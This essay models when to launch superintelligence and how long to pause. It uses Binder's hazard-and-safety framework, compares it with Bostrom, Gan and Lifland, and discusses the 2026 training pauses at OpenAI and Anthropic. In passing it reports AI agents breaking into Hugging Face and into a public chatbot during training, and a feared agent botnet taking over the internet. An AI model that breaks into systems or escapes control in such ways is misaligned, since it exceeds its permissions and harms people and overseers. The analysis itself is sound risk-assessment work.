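A ban on training large models may not stop factories from making chips or researchers from inventing better algorithms. Suppose that every year the stock of chips doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient. After a two-year pause, a developer could resume with 36 times the effective computing power it had at the start (own calculation). Without a pause, developers would have covered that range in several steps and could have studied a model at each one. Bostrom fears that a sudden jump would be riskier than steady progress and would give people no chance to adapt to the weaker models in between. This buildup of chips and algorithms, known as an overhang, raises q. The pause also lowers s to the extent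 that safety researchers learn from new models. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, and then nobody can control who launches it.

The harm from an overhang depends on how the pause ends. Governments that can stop all large training runs could presumably also limit the size of the first runs afterwards, so that developers use the accumulated computing power gradually. They would be much less likely to manage this if the pause collapsed because somebody had cheated.

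Elon Musk has suggested that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would keep the strongest models away from criminals for a while. But it would create an overhang of unreleased capabilities inside the companies, and it wouldn't prevent incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

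Another danger is that careful developers stop while others carry on, in secret or in less cooperative countries. The relevant q is then the risk that a launch by one of those others fails. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and wants tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In Binder's model, who launches matters only if one developer's launch is more likely to fail than another's. Amodei is partly concerned about a superintelligence that works as intended for an authoritarian government. To include that, the model would have to count a lasting tyranny as a failed launch, which would raise q for some developers however good their safety research is.

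A pause can raise h by causing conflict. Countries that sign an agreement may cheat, or accuse each other of cheating. If one great-power war in twenty would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and h is otherwise 1%, a one-year pause stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of a great-power war by 27 percentage points. If one in five would, the limit is about 7 points (own calculations). A diplomatic quarrel is therefore unlikely to cancel the benefit by itself, but a serious threat to bomb another country's data centres might. Bostrom adds that a pause could cause a recession, and that people who expect less from the future may fight harder over what there is.

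If a moratorium exempts national security, AI work may move from companies to the armed forces. Bostrom expects more emphasis on destructive uses there, which raises h, and perhaps less competent safety work, which lowers s. There would also be less public oversight and more opportunity for a small group to use AI to seize power.

A pause may also never end. In Binder's model that is as bad as extinction, though it would be much less bad if the hazard faded over time. Bostrom suggests that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone intending it, because people give immediate harms far more weight than distant ones. When the launch date arrives, the people in charge may postpone it, and do the same at every later date. A long overrun would be less harmful than a permanent pause. With h at 1%, the best delay in the 20% example is 8 years, and the pause could last about 19 years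 before it became worse than launching at the start (own calculation).

Even a campaign that fails could lower s. If campaigners predict disaster and none comes, people may stop listening to them. AI companies might respond to pressure by playing down the danger and giving their safety researchers less money and influence. Badly written rules could also lower s if researchers spend their time on paperwork that doesn't reduce the real risk.

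Bostrom also worries that a pause could come too early. People might decide it was pointless and refuse a later one, when developers have a system close to superintelligence to study and each month of pause may remove more risk. But an early pause could make a later one easier, because governments would already have trained inspectors and worked out how to check on each other.

### What the time can buy

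Delay can also lower the risks in the model. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In about four years, AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature that needs several years to pass a law on DNA screening or safety testing can't pass it during a one-year race. Screening would lower h, and tests that could block a dangerous launch would lower q.

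Such changes can outlast the pause. In the 20% example with h at 1%, the best plan gives humanity an 84% chance of a good outcome. If the first year of waiting lets governments halve h for all later years, the chance rises to 88%, and that year would be worth waiting even if the hazard during it were nearly 6%. If the year instead leaves h at 2% permanently, humanity can limit the damage by launching soon afterwards, and its chance of a good outcome is still 81% (own calculations). This is a strong reason to prefer pauses that people can end, because a world stuck in a pause has to live with the higher hazard.

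Slower AI development can also keep h from rising. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If weaker AI makes the wait dangerous, a pause removes part of the reason to hurry when it stops developers from building more capable versions of that AI, but not when it delays only the final launch.

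Extra time has other benefits that don't appear in h, q or s, because the model counts only the chance of survival. For example, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slower transition also aims to reduce mass job loss and the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, according to Axios.

### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares three ways of pausing. In the first, the leading developer uses its lead to stop and take extra precautions before a competitor catches up. This pause requires no new regulator and ends by itself, so it adds little to h and is very unlikely to become permanent. If the danger is obvious enough, the competitor may agree to stop too.

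Such a pause can't last long. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart and usually lead Chinese models by six to twelve months at most. If s is 10%, a three-month pause lowers a 20% transition risk only to 19.5% (own calculation). If Bostrom's burst of safety progress occurs, the same pause lowers it to 14.8%.

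A government could impose a longer pause on all the developers in its country, but this would carry a greater risk of militarisation and of the pause continuing after it has served its purpose. Bostrom thinks officials who impose a pause for technical reasons will find it easier to lift than politicians who impose one in response to a mass movement against superintelligence itself.

Instead of a moratorium, a government could let developers proceed whenever they meet a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, but that it would be hard to write sensible criteria precisely enough. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI proposed capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning,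 according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

An international agreement could last for years and cover military projects as well. It is also the most likely of the three to become permanent, since development could not continue anywhere else. Enforcing it tightly might lead to a worldwide tyranny, but loose enforcement would leave development to the least cooperative states and to secret programmes. Bostrom is more hopeful about limited deals. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, for example, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

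A long pause can be worth a larger risk of becoming permanent because it improves safety more. In the 20% example with h at 1%, the best delay is 8 years, which is better than an immediate launch as long as the chance of the pause becoming permanent is below about 5%. With h at 0.1%, the best delay is 30 years and the limit is about 17% (own calculations).

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues for an international deal because he thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to convince China that the offer is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

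Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The question is useful because Amodei gives several objections at once. An agreement that included China would address his worry about authoritarian states, but not his belief that people can build AI safely and would lose great benefits by stopping. That belief is a claim about q and the value of an early launch.

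The response to Amodei's first call for a slowdown doesn't show that the call raised h. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. These reactions resemble one of the harms Bostrom lists, in which a push for a pause draws attention to AI's strategic importance and intensifies the rivalry. But the two governments were already rivals over AI, and Amodei's second essay welcomes American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

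### Actors with more to fear from waiting

Whoever decides when to launch may not be trying to maximise humanity's chances, because most actors, as Binder points out, care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants. Suppose humanity's h is 0.1% a year, but a government that fears a nuclear attack puts its own yearly chance of destruction at 1%. With s at 10%, the launch threshold is about 1% for humanity and about 9% for the government. If the transition risk is between these levels, the government prefers to launch, although humanity would do better to wait.

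Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could make the world less safe. Suppose the technique lowers the transition risk from 12% to 8%. The government would have waited at 12%, but it launches at 8%, which is eight times the risk that humanity should accept. Binder calls this a risk compensation effect. It is similar to the worry that drivers go faster because they are wearing seat belts.

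The launch is premature, but the technique doesn't necessarily do harm. Without it, the government would have waited a little under three years for ordinary progress to bring the risk down to 9%, and then launched anyway. Humanity's chance of a good outcome would have been 90.7%, compared with 92% after the early launch. The technique does harm only if something might have restrained the government during those three years. If a treaty had delayed the launch until the risk was 1%, humanity's chance would have been 96.6%. Publishing the technique is a mistake if the chance of such a treaty was above about 23% (own calculations).

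A race can raise an actor's threshold much further. If a government thinks losing the race would be as bad as being destroyed, it will add the yearly chance of losing to its own h. At a total of 10% a year, its threshold is 50% (own calculation). An actor that believes the winner takes everything could therefore launch at a risk it would reject if it had no rivals.

Knowing what rivals are doing could lower that threshold. OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). It argues that shared standards would let companies take precautions without falling behind (InfoCom). If an agreement cut the government's estimate of its own hazard from 1% to 0.5%, its launch threshold would fall from 9% to about 5% (own calculation), and safety techniques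 would then be less dangerous to share.

### The pauses of 2026

In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it says came at a "real competitive cost". InfoCom cites a report linking the pause to several security incidents, including one in which an agent got access to a public chatbot during a training task. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved engineers to securing its systems.

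On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and WPXI reports that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is too slow. Amodei said no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors evidently didn't think the delay would be ruinous.

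These are small examples of a developer using its lead. They show that a leading company can stop part of its work for weeks without a law requiring it, but not that it could stop everything for a year. Altman says that pacing doesn't mean stopping, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, and OpenAI now draws up a safety case before any large training run of a kind it expects to make a model much more capable. Both companies have continued to release advanced models, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

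Pausing one part of AI development may hardly delay the rest. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because its other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He expects more from a waiting period during which developers can't use a new, significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying one of 14 days.

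| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These figures are Lifland's, and they are very uncertain. Lifland assumes that developers apply the waiting period to one model after another, which is why it achieves more than a single pause would.

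If s is 10%, six extra weeks lower a 20% transition risk by 0.23 percentage points, and three extra days lower it by less than 0.02 (own calculations). The main benefit of Anthropic's delay may therefore come from moving people to safety work, which could raise s even without a delay. Nobody outside the company can tell yet how large that benefit is.

The effect on h is mixed. OpenAI's pause presumably reduced the chance of another break-in by an agent in training or testing, but a training pause doesn't reduce the risk from models that people already use. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* relays a report that militants in northern Yemen used Claude, Anthropic's model, while developing guidance software for rockets. Claude blocked many of their requests but answered some, and the militants failed to make the weapons. They could have used Claude this way during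 a pause in pretraining.

Amodei hopes for much more than six weeks. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, but that researchers can learn a lot from current models. With s at 10%, though, two years would lower a 20% risk only to 16.4%, and s would have to be about 35% to halve it in that time. Bostrom's assumed burst of progress would lower the 20% risk to 11.4% in one year (own calculations), so Amodei's hope is reasonable if something like that burst has already begun. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI to help them.

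The 2026 pauses can't settle this disagreement, because nobody estimated q before and after them. Outside evaluators might eventually help. Amodei has promised them roughly the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz says that the laboratories have given them less, partly to protect intellectual property. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did review Anthropic's internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If rivals have sped up as much, they can close a given gap in capability in about half the time, which leaves the leader less time to pause alone.

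## How sensitive the best delay is to each estimate

Nobody has measured h, q0 or s, so it matters how far an error in each would move the best launch date and how much harm the wrong date would do. If q0 is 20%, s is 10% and h is 1%, Binder's rule gives a delay of 7.9 years and an 84.0% chance of a good outcome.

### Changing one estimate at a time

The interim hazard moves the date furthest from this starting point (own calculations).

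| Interim hazard h | Best delay | Chance of a good outcome | Reduction in delay per extra 0.01 points of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 53 years | 99.4% | 10 years |
| 0.03% | 42 years | 98.5% | 3.3 years |
| 0.1% | 30 years | 96.1% | 1 year |
| 0.3% | 19 years | 91.6% | 4 months |
| 1% | 7.9 years | 84.0% | 1 month |
| 2% | 1.8 years | 80.3% | 2 weeks |
| 3% | none | 80.0% | none |

The last column comes from the slope of the delay with respect to h, which is

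−1/(h(h + s))

The slope holds only for small changes in h, but larger increases also shorten the delay more when h starts low. Raising h from 0.1% to 0.2% shortens it by 6.8 years, while raising h from 1% to 1.1% shortens it by about 10 months (own calculations).

Small hazards matter so much because the delay depends on the proportional change in h. Raising h from 0.01% to 0.02% adds only one chance in 10,000 per year, which a forecaster could easily miss, but it doubles h and so shortens the delay by about seven years.

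Above the threshold, each doubling of the starting risk, q0, adds 6.9 years to the best delay. This is how long safety work takes to halve the risk (own calculations).

| Transition risk now, q0 | Best delay | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 95.0% |
| 10% | 1 year | 90.0% |
| 20% | 7.9 years | 84.0% |
| 40% | 15 years | 78.4% |
| 80% | 22 years | 73.1% |

The rate of safety progress appears to matter least (own calculations).

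| Rate of safety progress s | Best delay | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 80.0% |
| 4% | none | 80.0% |
| 5% | 3.6 years | 80.3% |
| 10% | 7.9 years | 84.0% |
| 20% | 7.2 years | 88.6% |
| 30% | 6.1 years | 91.1% |
| 50% | 4.6 years | 93.6% |

That appearance results from the choice of starting point. The delay is longest at intermediate rates of progress. With h at 1%, it peaks when s is about 11.5%, close to the starting value of 10%, so large changes to s in either direction shorten it. With h at 0.1%, the same range of s gives delays from 9 to 80 years (own calculations). A table that varies only one estimate can't show this because it holds the others fixed.

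### A wrong date and what it costs

A planner can be badly wrong about the date and lose very little. Near the best date, launching x years too early or too late lowers the chance of a good outcome by a fraction of roughly

½ × h(h + s) × x²

The slope has the same h(h + s) in its denominator, so the best date is most sensitive to h when h is small. This is also when a wrong date does the least harm. The loss from missing the best date by five years is 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points if h is 1%, but 0.10 to 0.15 points if h is 0.1% (own calculations).

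Larger errors lead to greater losses than this, and the loss depends on whether the estimate is too high or too low. In the table, only the mistaken estimate differs from its starting value (own calculations).

| Planner believes | Truth | Planner waits | Best wait | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.1% | h = 1% | 30 years | 8 years | 10.7 |
| h = 1% | h = 0.1% | 8 years | 30 years | 5.9 |
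| q0 = 20% | q0 = 80% | 8 years | 22 years | 14.3 |
| q0 = 80% | q0 = 20% | 22 years | 8 years | 5.4 |
| s = 10% | s = 1% | 8 years | none | 4.7 |
| s = 1% | s = 10% | none | 8 years | 4.0 |
| s = 10% | s = 50% | 8 years | 5 years | 1.5 |

Estimating h at 0.1% when it is really 1%, or the reverse, puts the launch 22 years from the best date. If h is really 1%, the launch comes 22 years late. Those extra years carry about a 20% risk of catastrophe, and safety work in that time removes only 8 points of transition risk. If h is really 0.1%, the launch comes 22 years early, which avoids about 2 points of interim risk but leaves those 8 points of transition risk in place.

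The most harmful error in the table is assuming a starting risk of 20% when it is actually 80%. The planner then launches 14 years early, at a transition risk of 36% instead of 9%. Underestimating q0 can therefore do more harm than an error in h, even though q0 affects the best launch date less.

### Planning without knowing the hazard

Suppose the hazard h is either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability, and nobody can tell which. The best delay is 30 years in the first case and 8 years in the second. The best single delay is 13.9 years, which gives an 88.2% chance of a good outcome. Waiting 19 years, the average of 30 and 8, lowers that chance to 87.7%. Applying Binder's rule to the average hazard of 0.55% gives a delay of 13.4 years, which is almost as good as 13.9 (own calculations).

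The extra half year arises because each year without a catastrophe is slight evidence for the lower hazard. The probability that h is 0.1% rises from 50% to 53% after 14 such years, 57% after 30, and 71% after a century (own calculations).

A planner who chose 13.9 years has already taken into account that surviving the wait is evidence of a lower hazard. The launch happens only if humanity survives until then, so the calculation gives more weight to the lower hazard from the start. If the planner learns nothing during the wait except that humanity has survived, being able to change the date adds no value.

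A revisable plan is better than a fixed one once people can learn about h in other ways. If researchers determined h within eight years, the world could launch in year 8 or year 30, depending on the result, and the chance of a good outcome would be 90.0% instead of 88.2%. If people learned h only on the planned launch date, the chance would still be 89.4%, because they could call off the launch if the hazard turned out to be low. Postponing the launch would be worthwhile if an answer were due within about another five years (own calculations).

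Close calls might provide some of that evidence. If they happen ten times as often as catastrophes, ten years without either would raise the probability of the lower hazard to 73%, compared with 52% from survival alone. One close call in those ten years would lower it to 21% (own calculations). The assumed ratio is the weak point, because a government that handles crises well may have many close calls and little risk of catastrophe.

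Uncertainty about q0 doesn't change the best fixed launch date as long as its average stays the same, because P falls in a straight line as q0 rises. Uncertainty about s makes the best date earlier. With h at 1%, the best delay is 4.8 years if s is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, compared with 7.9 years if s is known to be 10% (own calculations). The delay is shorter because most of the work is done early if progress is fast, and further waiting achieves little if it is slow.

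With the other estimates at their starting values, finding out immediately whether q0 is 5% or 35% raises the chance of a good outcome by 3.2 percentage points. Finding out which of the two values of h is correct raises it by just under 2 points, and so does finding out which value of s is correct (own calculations). These gains depend on the pairs of values chosen, but they are a reason to spend money on testing systems even if the results would shift the best date by less than a better forecast of war would.

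### Estimates that move together

Trying every combination of low and high values for the estimates, as planners often do, is misleading if the same causes affect all of them. Governments that let dangerous technologies spread may also let companies neglect safety research and launch carelessly designed systems. Then h and q0 would be high and s would be low.

The best delay is 11 years in a careful world, where h is 0.3%, q0 is 10% and s is 15%, and 7 years in a careless one, where h is 2%, q0 is 40% and s is 5%. The chance of a good outcome is 95% in the careful world and 62% in the careless one. Taking each estimate from either world gives best delays from zero to 39 years, with the longest coming from the careful world's h and the careless world's q0 and s (own calculations).

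In this example, treating the estimates as independent greatly exaggerates the disagreement about the date. It matters less to a planner choosing one date for both worlds, because the best delay is about 8 years with or without that assumption. But the assumption overstates the chance of a good outcome at that date, giving 80% when the true average is 79% (own calculations).

Evidence about one estimate is then also evidence about the others, so the same incident can seem a reason to hurry or to wait, depending on how many estimates the planner changes. Suppose a planner who believed they were in the careful world learns that AI agents have broken into another company's network. If the planner raises only h, from 0.3% to 2%, the best choice under Binder's rule is to launch at once. If the planner concludes that this is the careless world and changes all three estimates, the best choice is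 to wait 7 years (own calculations).

h and s could also rise together, because more capable AI may help both criminals and safety researchers. With q0 at 20%, an h of 3% and an s of 30% give a best delay of under 3 years, while an h of 0.3% and an s of 3% give 26 years (own calculations). The threshold is the same in both cases, but the transition risk falls to it ten times faster in the first.

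### How the models compare

The models differ in their objectives and in the dangers they include, as well as in their values for h, q0 and s.

| Model | What it maximises | Danger it counts during the wait | Typical delay | What would reverse its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Humanity's chance of a good outcome | Catastrophes from which humanity never recovers | With q0 at 20%: 8 years if h is 1%, 30 if h is 0.1% | Safety work achieves nothing, or the hazard fades without a launch |
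| Bostrom, one launch date | Years of life for people now alive | Death from any cause, 2.5% a year | 8 months if q0 is 20%, 9 years if it is 50% | People would give up some of their own years for later generations |
| Bostrom, two phases | The same years, discounted and adjusted for quality | The same | Hurry to AGI, then pause for months or a few years | No burst of safety progress after AGI, or no chance to pause |
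| Jones, with waiting added | Wellbeing from consumption and longer lives | None, but waiting delays growth | About 14 years if q0 is 20% and γ is 2 | Extra wealth keeps adding to wellbeing |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Discounted wellbeing, judged by the resulting chance of lasting survival | Danger from technology in general | None, since faster growth is usually safer | Safety improves with time and not with wealth |
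| Acemoglu and Lensman | Welfare while society learns about harms | None, but waiting delays the benefits | Gradual adoption | People learn about harms only through use |
| Gan | Nothing single: he seeks rules that limit both danger and delay | Loss of control of AI already in use | Up to 12 months | Safety research is much less productive than he assumes |

(The 14 years in the row for Jones is an own calculation.)

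The delays in the table can't be averaged into a consensus, because they are calculated for different goals. For a 20% starting risk, one planner could accept Bostrom's 8 months and another Binder's 30 years without disagreeing about any fact. Haggstrom criticizes this choice of goal, which he can do without disputing any estimate of risk.

### Which estimates matter most

Once the goal is fixed, the estimates can be ranked by how uncertain each one is and how much it changes the best delay (own calculations).

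| Estimate | Range | Best delay if h is 1% | Best delay if h is 0.1% | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1% to 50% | 0 to 8 years | 9 to 80 years | No measurements |
| h | 0.01% to 3% | 0 to 53 years over its whole range | | Forecasts of related events, and a survival record that makes the highest values unlikely |
| q0 | 5% to 80% | 0 to 22 years | 16 to 44 years | Opinions from under 0.01% to near certainty |

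The rate of safety progress, s, ranks first. Most extinction forecasts that exclude AI imply an interim hazard, h, well below 1%, and at such hazards s changes the best delay more than any other estimate does. Nobody has measured s. The interim hazard ranks second because it has a large effect but there is at least some evidence about it.

Opinions about q0 vary extremely widely, but it ranks third among the estimates in its effect on the best delay. It doesn't affect the launch threshold, and raising it from 80% to 99% adds only about two years to the delay (own calculation). Judging by the table of losses, though, q0 may well have the largest effect on the chance of a good outcome.

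Bostrom's published tables support this order for the launch date. In his version with a 3% discount rate, mild risk aversion and a life twice as good after the launch, if safety progress is 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the transition risk is between 17.9% and 21.6%, for every starting risk from 20% to 99%. With the starting risk held at 80%, raising progress from 0.1% to 99% a year cuts the risk at launch from 70.8% to 0.6% and the delay from 123 years to one.

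Risk aversion matters much less in his results. With a 50% starting risk and progress of 10% a year, the best delay is 6.7 years without risk aversion and between 7.7 and 9.0 years across his three risk-aversion settings. The effect is larger when progress is very slow. At 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately without risk aversion, but to wait 7.1 years under his strongest setting.

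Bostrom concludes that long waits require a very high starting risk, but this doesn't hold in Binder's model. Binder's rule can justify an 80-year wait at a starting risk of 20% if h is 0.1%. The results differ mainly because Bostrom counts ordinary deaths.

Readers of his post also questioned how useful such tables are. One didn't know what to conclude from answers that ranged from zero to 1,000 years. Another objected that he shows how a medical breakthrough would lengthen the best pause but never estimates how likely a breakthrough is. This is a fair criticism of sensitivity analysis in general, since an estimate can look important only because someone tried an absurd value for it. The ranking above would also change if the estimates were varied over different ranges.

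Some models fix an important estimate by assumption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which describes two countries racing to deploy AGI, assumes that the rate of safety learning is always positive (s > 0). This excludes the case in which waiting is useless. It also assumes that deployment without any safety testing almost guarantees misalignment (q0 close to 100%). The paper leaves the best deployment time to future research, but under Binder's rule a q0 of 100% would lengthen the 8-year delay to 24 years (own calculation).

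### Testing the ranking on laboratory models

Gan also treats the productivity of safety research as the central unknown. He asks when a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly hazard of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months. In his scenario, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling without safety work, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay.

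If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both guarantees. He can show that a plan in which the laboratory does a year of safety research and then repeats its normal development path would work, but only if the research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. His assumed rate is equivalent to an s of about 103% a year, compared with Binder's 10%, though it applies to the last stretch of development, where Bostrom also expects rapid progress.

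Gan fitted that rate to a judgement from the AI Futures Project that strict safety rules would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. He represents those rules as a 12-month pause. If the pause reduced the chance only to 60%, s would be about 44%, and under the same ceiling the required safety work would take more than 31 months, which is longer than the laboratory has (own calculation). Whether the regulator can keep both promises therefore depends on one group's guess about the effect of untried rules.

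The overall chance of catastrophe seems not to matter in his model. The required productivity stays the same when he lowers that chance from 75% to 25%, 10% or 5%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports a similar result, since its productivity estimate and thresholds depend only on ratios between hazards. These results seem to strongly support ranking q0 last.

But in Gan's test the ceiling falls along with the danger. If the regulator kept the original ceiling of about 4.9% a month and the full-speed chance of catastrophe were 10%, the laboratory would need about 6 months of safety work instead of 17 (own calculation). Binder's model shows the same pattern. Cutting both q0 and h to a tenth of their starting values shortens the delay only from 7.9 years to 7.0, whereas cutting q0 alone reduces it to zero (own calculations). So q0 has little effect on the delay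 only if the danger of waiting rises and falls with it.

These laboratory models also make an assumption about whether safety research lowers the risk of waiting, and it can change the answer more than any estimate in the ranking. In Binder's model, safety research lowers q but does not change h. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been, and the danger from existing AI keeps falling during a pause. Gan makes the same assumption. In his simplest version, a pause that is worthwhile on its first day stays worthwhile indefinitely, because each further month reduces the danger of waiting and the danger of continuing by the same proportion. Two years of pause would leave an 18% chance of catastrophe, and three years about 8% (own calculations). His pauses end only because a rival would catch up.

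If safety work lowered h by 10% a year as well as q, the starting case would have no best date, because the chance of a good outcome would keep rising towards 90.5% for as long as the world waited. This assumption is reasonable for the danger that existing AI escapes control, but alignment research does not reduce the risk from nuclear weapons. If half of the 1% hazard came from AI and fell in this way while the other half stayed constant, the best delay would be 12 years instead of 8 (own calculations). A planner choosing a date therefore needs to know which risks make up h as well as how large it is.
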